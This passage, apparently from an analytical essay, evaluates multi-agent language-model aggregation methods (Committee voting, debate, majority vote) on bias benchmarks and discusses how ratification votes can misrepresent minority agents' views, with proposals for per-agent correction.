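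The next table compares one model with groups of seven, all chosen by a program trained to pick suitable models for each question. The averages across the eight categories are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Age | Average of eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Each model reads the earlier answers and the last one decides | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 0.24 | 0.18 |
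| Committee | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debate | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The Committee did much better than voting and almost as well as debate, which took longer. With five models working one after another, a question took 40.68 seconds in a Committee and 63.10 in a debate, compared with 3.12 for one model. The chain of models did worst, partly because it ran from the least biased model to the most biased, which gave the final answer. Reversing the order lowered the chain's age score from 0.41 to 0.34.

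Two features of the data weaken the case for the Committee. Seven of its eight scores are the same with three models as with five, which would be a surprising coincidence and may be a copying error. The Committee's advantage also depends on which single model it is compared with. In Du and colleagues' list of individual results, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 0.02 on its own, far below the Committee's 0.10, although the two figures may not cover the same questions.

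The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratification vote, because the Committee differs from majority voting in having both a coordinator and a ratification step. Du and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected a motion or how often the fallback decided the answer. If the models nearly always approved the first motion, any gain over majority voting came from the coordinator.

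### Approving an answer and recognising your own view

The Committee's voting prompt instructs each model to vote "based on your own values and evaluation". It contains the question, the possible answers and the motion, but not the model's earlier reply. The vote therefore shows whether each model supports the answer, but not whether the answer fairly represents that model's earlier reply.

A majority threshold can't protect a minority from misrepresentation. If the judge in the release example drafts "The reviewers agree to release with monitoring", A, B and C may well approve, and the draft passes three to one. D's rejection proves that the sentence is false, yet the system publishes it. A better procedure would ask each agent whether it supports the recommendation and whether the draft accurately states the agent's position and reasons. A majority could settle the recommendation, but D's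 answer about accuracy should alone decide whether the judge must recheck its description of D.

Direct tests of the accuracy question are hard to find. The agents in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* answer a question of this kind, but the paper doesn't test whether they would notice a misstatement.

The closest evidence from people is in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, in which 4,500 participants each wrote an opinion and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well a model's summary represented it. Their opinions weren't among those the model had summarised, so a low rating might just mean that nobody in the original group had made the same point. When language models rated the same summaries against the same opinions, their ratings correlated with the participants' at only about 0.30 to 0.35. Each opinion had a single human rater, so noise in the human ratings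 may have lowered the correlation. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model can tell whether a summary represents a position fairly, even a position the model wrote itself.

### Would the agents approve anything?

If agents approve most drafts they see, their approval will give false assurance about a bad merged answer. Suppose three agents check a draft independently, and each behaves like the feedback validators above, accepting 96% of accurate drafts and rejecting 25% of inaccurate ones.

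| Rule | Inaccurate drafts rejected | Accurate drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 25% | 4% |
| Two of three must object | 16% | 0.5% |
| Any one objection is enough | 58% | 12% |

Majority voting makes the problem worse, because inaccurate drafts rarely draw two objections. A veto catches more of these drafts but also raises more false alarms. The validation study also found that a "minority veto" reduced the bias more than majority voting did, though its effect was still limited because the validators were poor at detecting errors. The gain would be smaller than the table suggests if the checkers were copies of one model, since copies tend to miss the same errors.

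However, models don't always lean towards approval. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions about legal texts to five models in different forms. In English, changing a neutral choice into a yes-or-no question made every model favour the option that corresponded to "no". Most models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, and the German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern. The result of a ratification vote could therefore depend on whether the prompt asks "Is this draft fair to you?" or "Is this draft unfair to you?" Developers can ask both questions and treat contradictory answers as no answer.

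Agents also reject proposals when they have something at stake. In the negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents accepted 47.7% to 60.4% of honest proposals and 15.0% to 28.2% of those from an adversary. But they were more willing to accept proposals from agents they trusted, by 9.0 to 39.9 percentage points on average. Agents might therefore approve a draft that misstates someone's view if it comes from a coordinator with a good reputation.

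Asking agents to correct the draft instead of voting on it would make blind approval harder. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes a system for reviewing research papers in which each agent's comments go to five peers. If at least three oppose a comment, the system discards it. Otherwise the comment returns to its author, which can keep, revise or withdraw it. Each agent therefore controls the wording of its own comments, but a majority of peers can still eliminate a correct comment before its author can revise it.

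A synthesising judge could give agents the same control without the majority's power to delete. Each agent would receive the sentences about its own position, next to its saved reply, and could propose replacements. The provenance check would apply to the replacements too. For example, D could replace "some test instability remains" with "a failed test left a customer charged", which its reply supports, but not with "the payment code is broken", which goes beyond what it reported.
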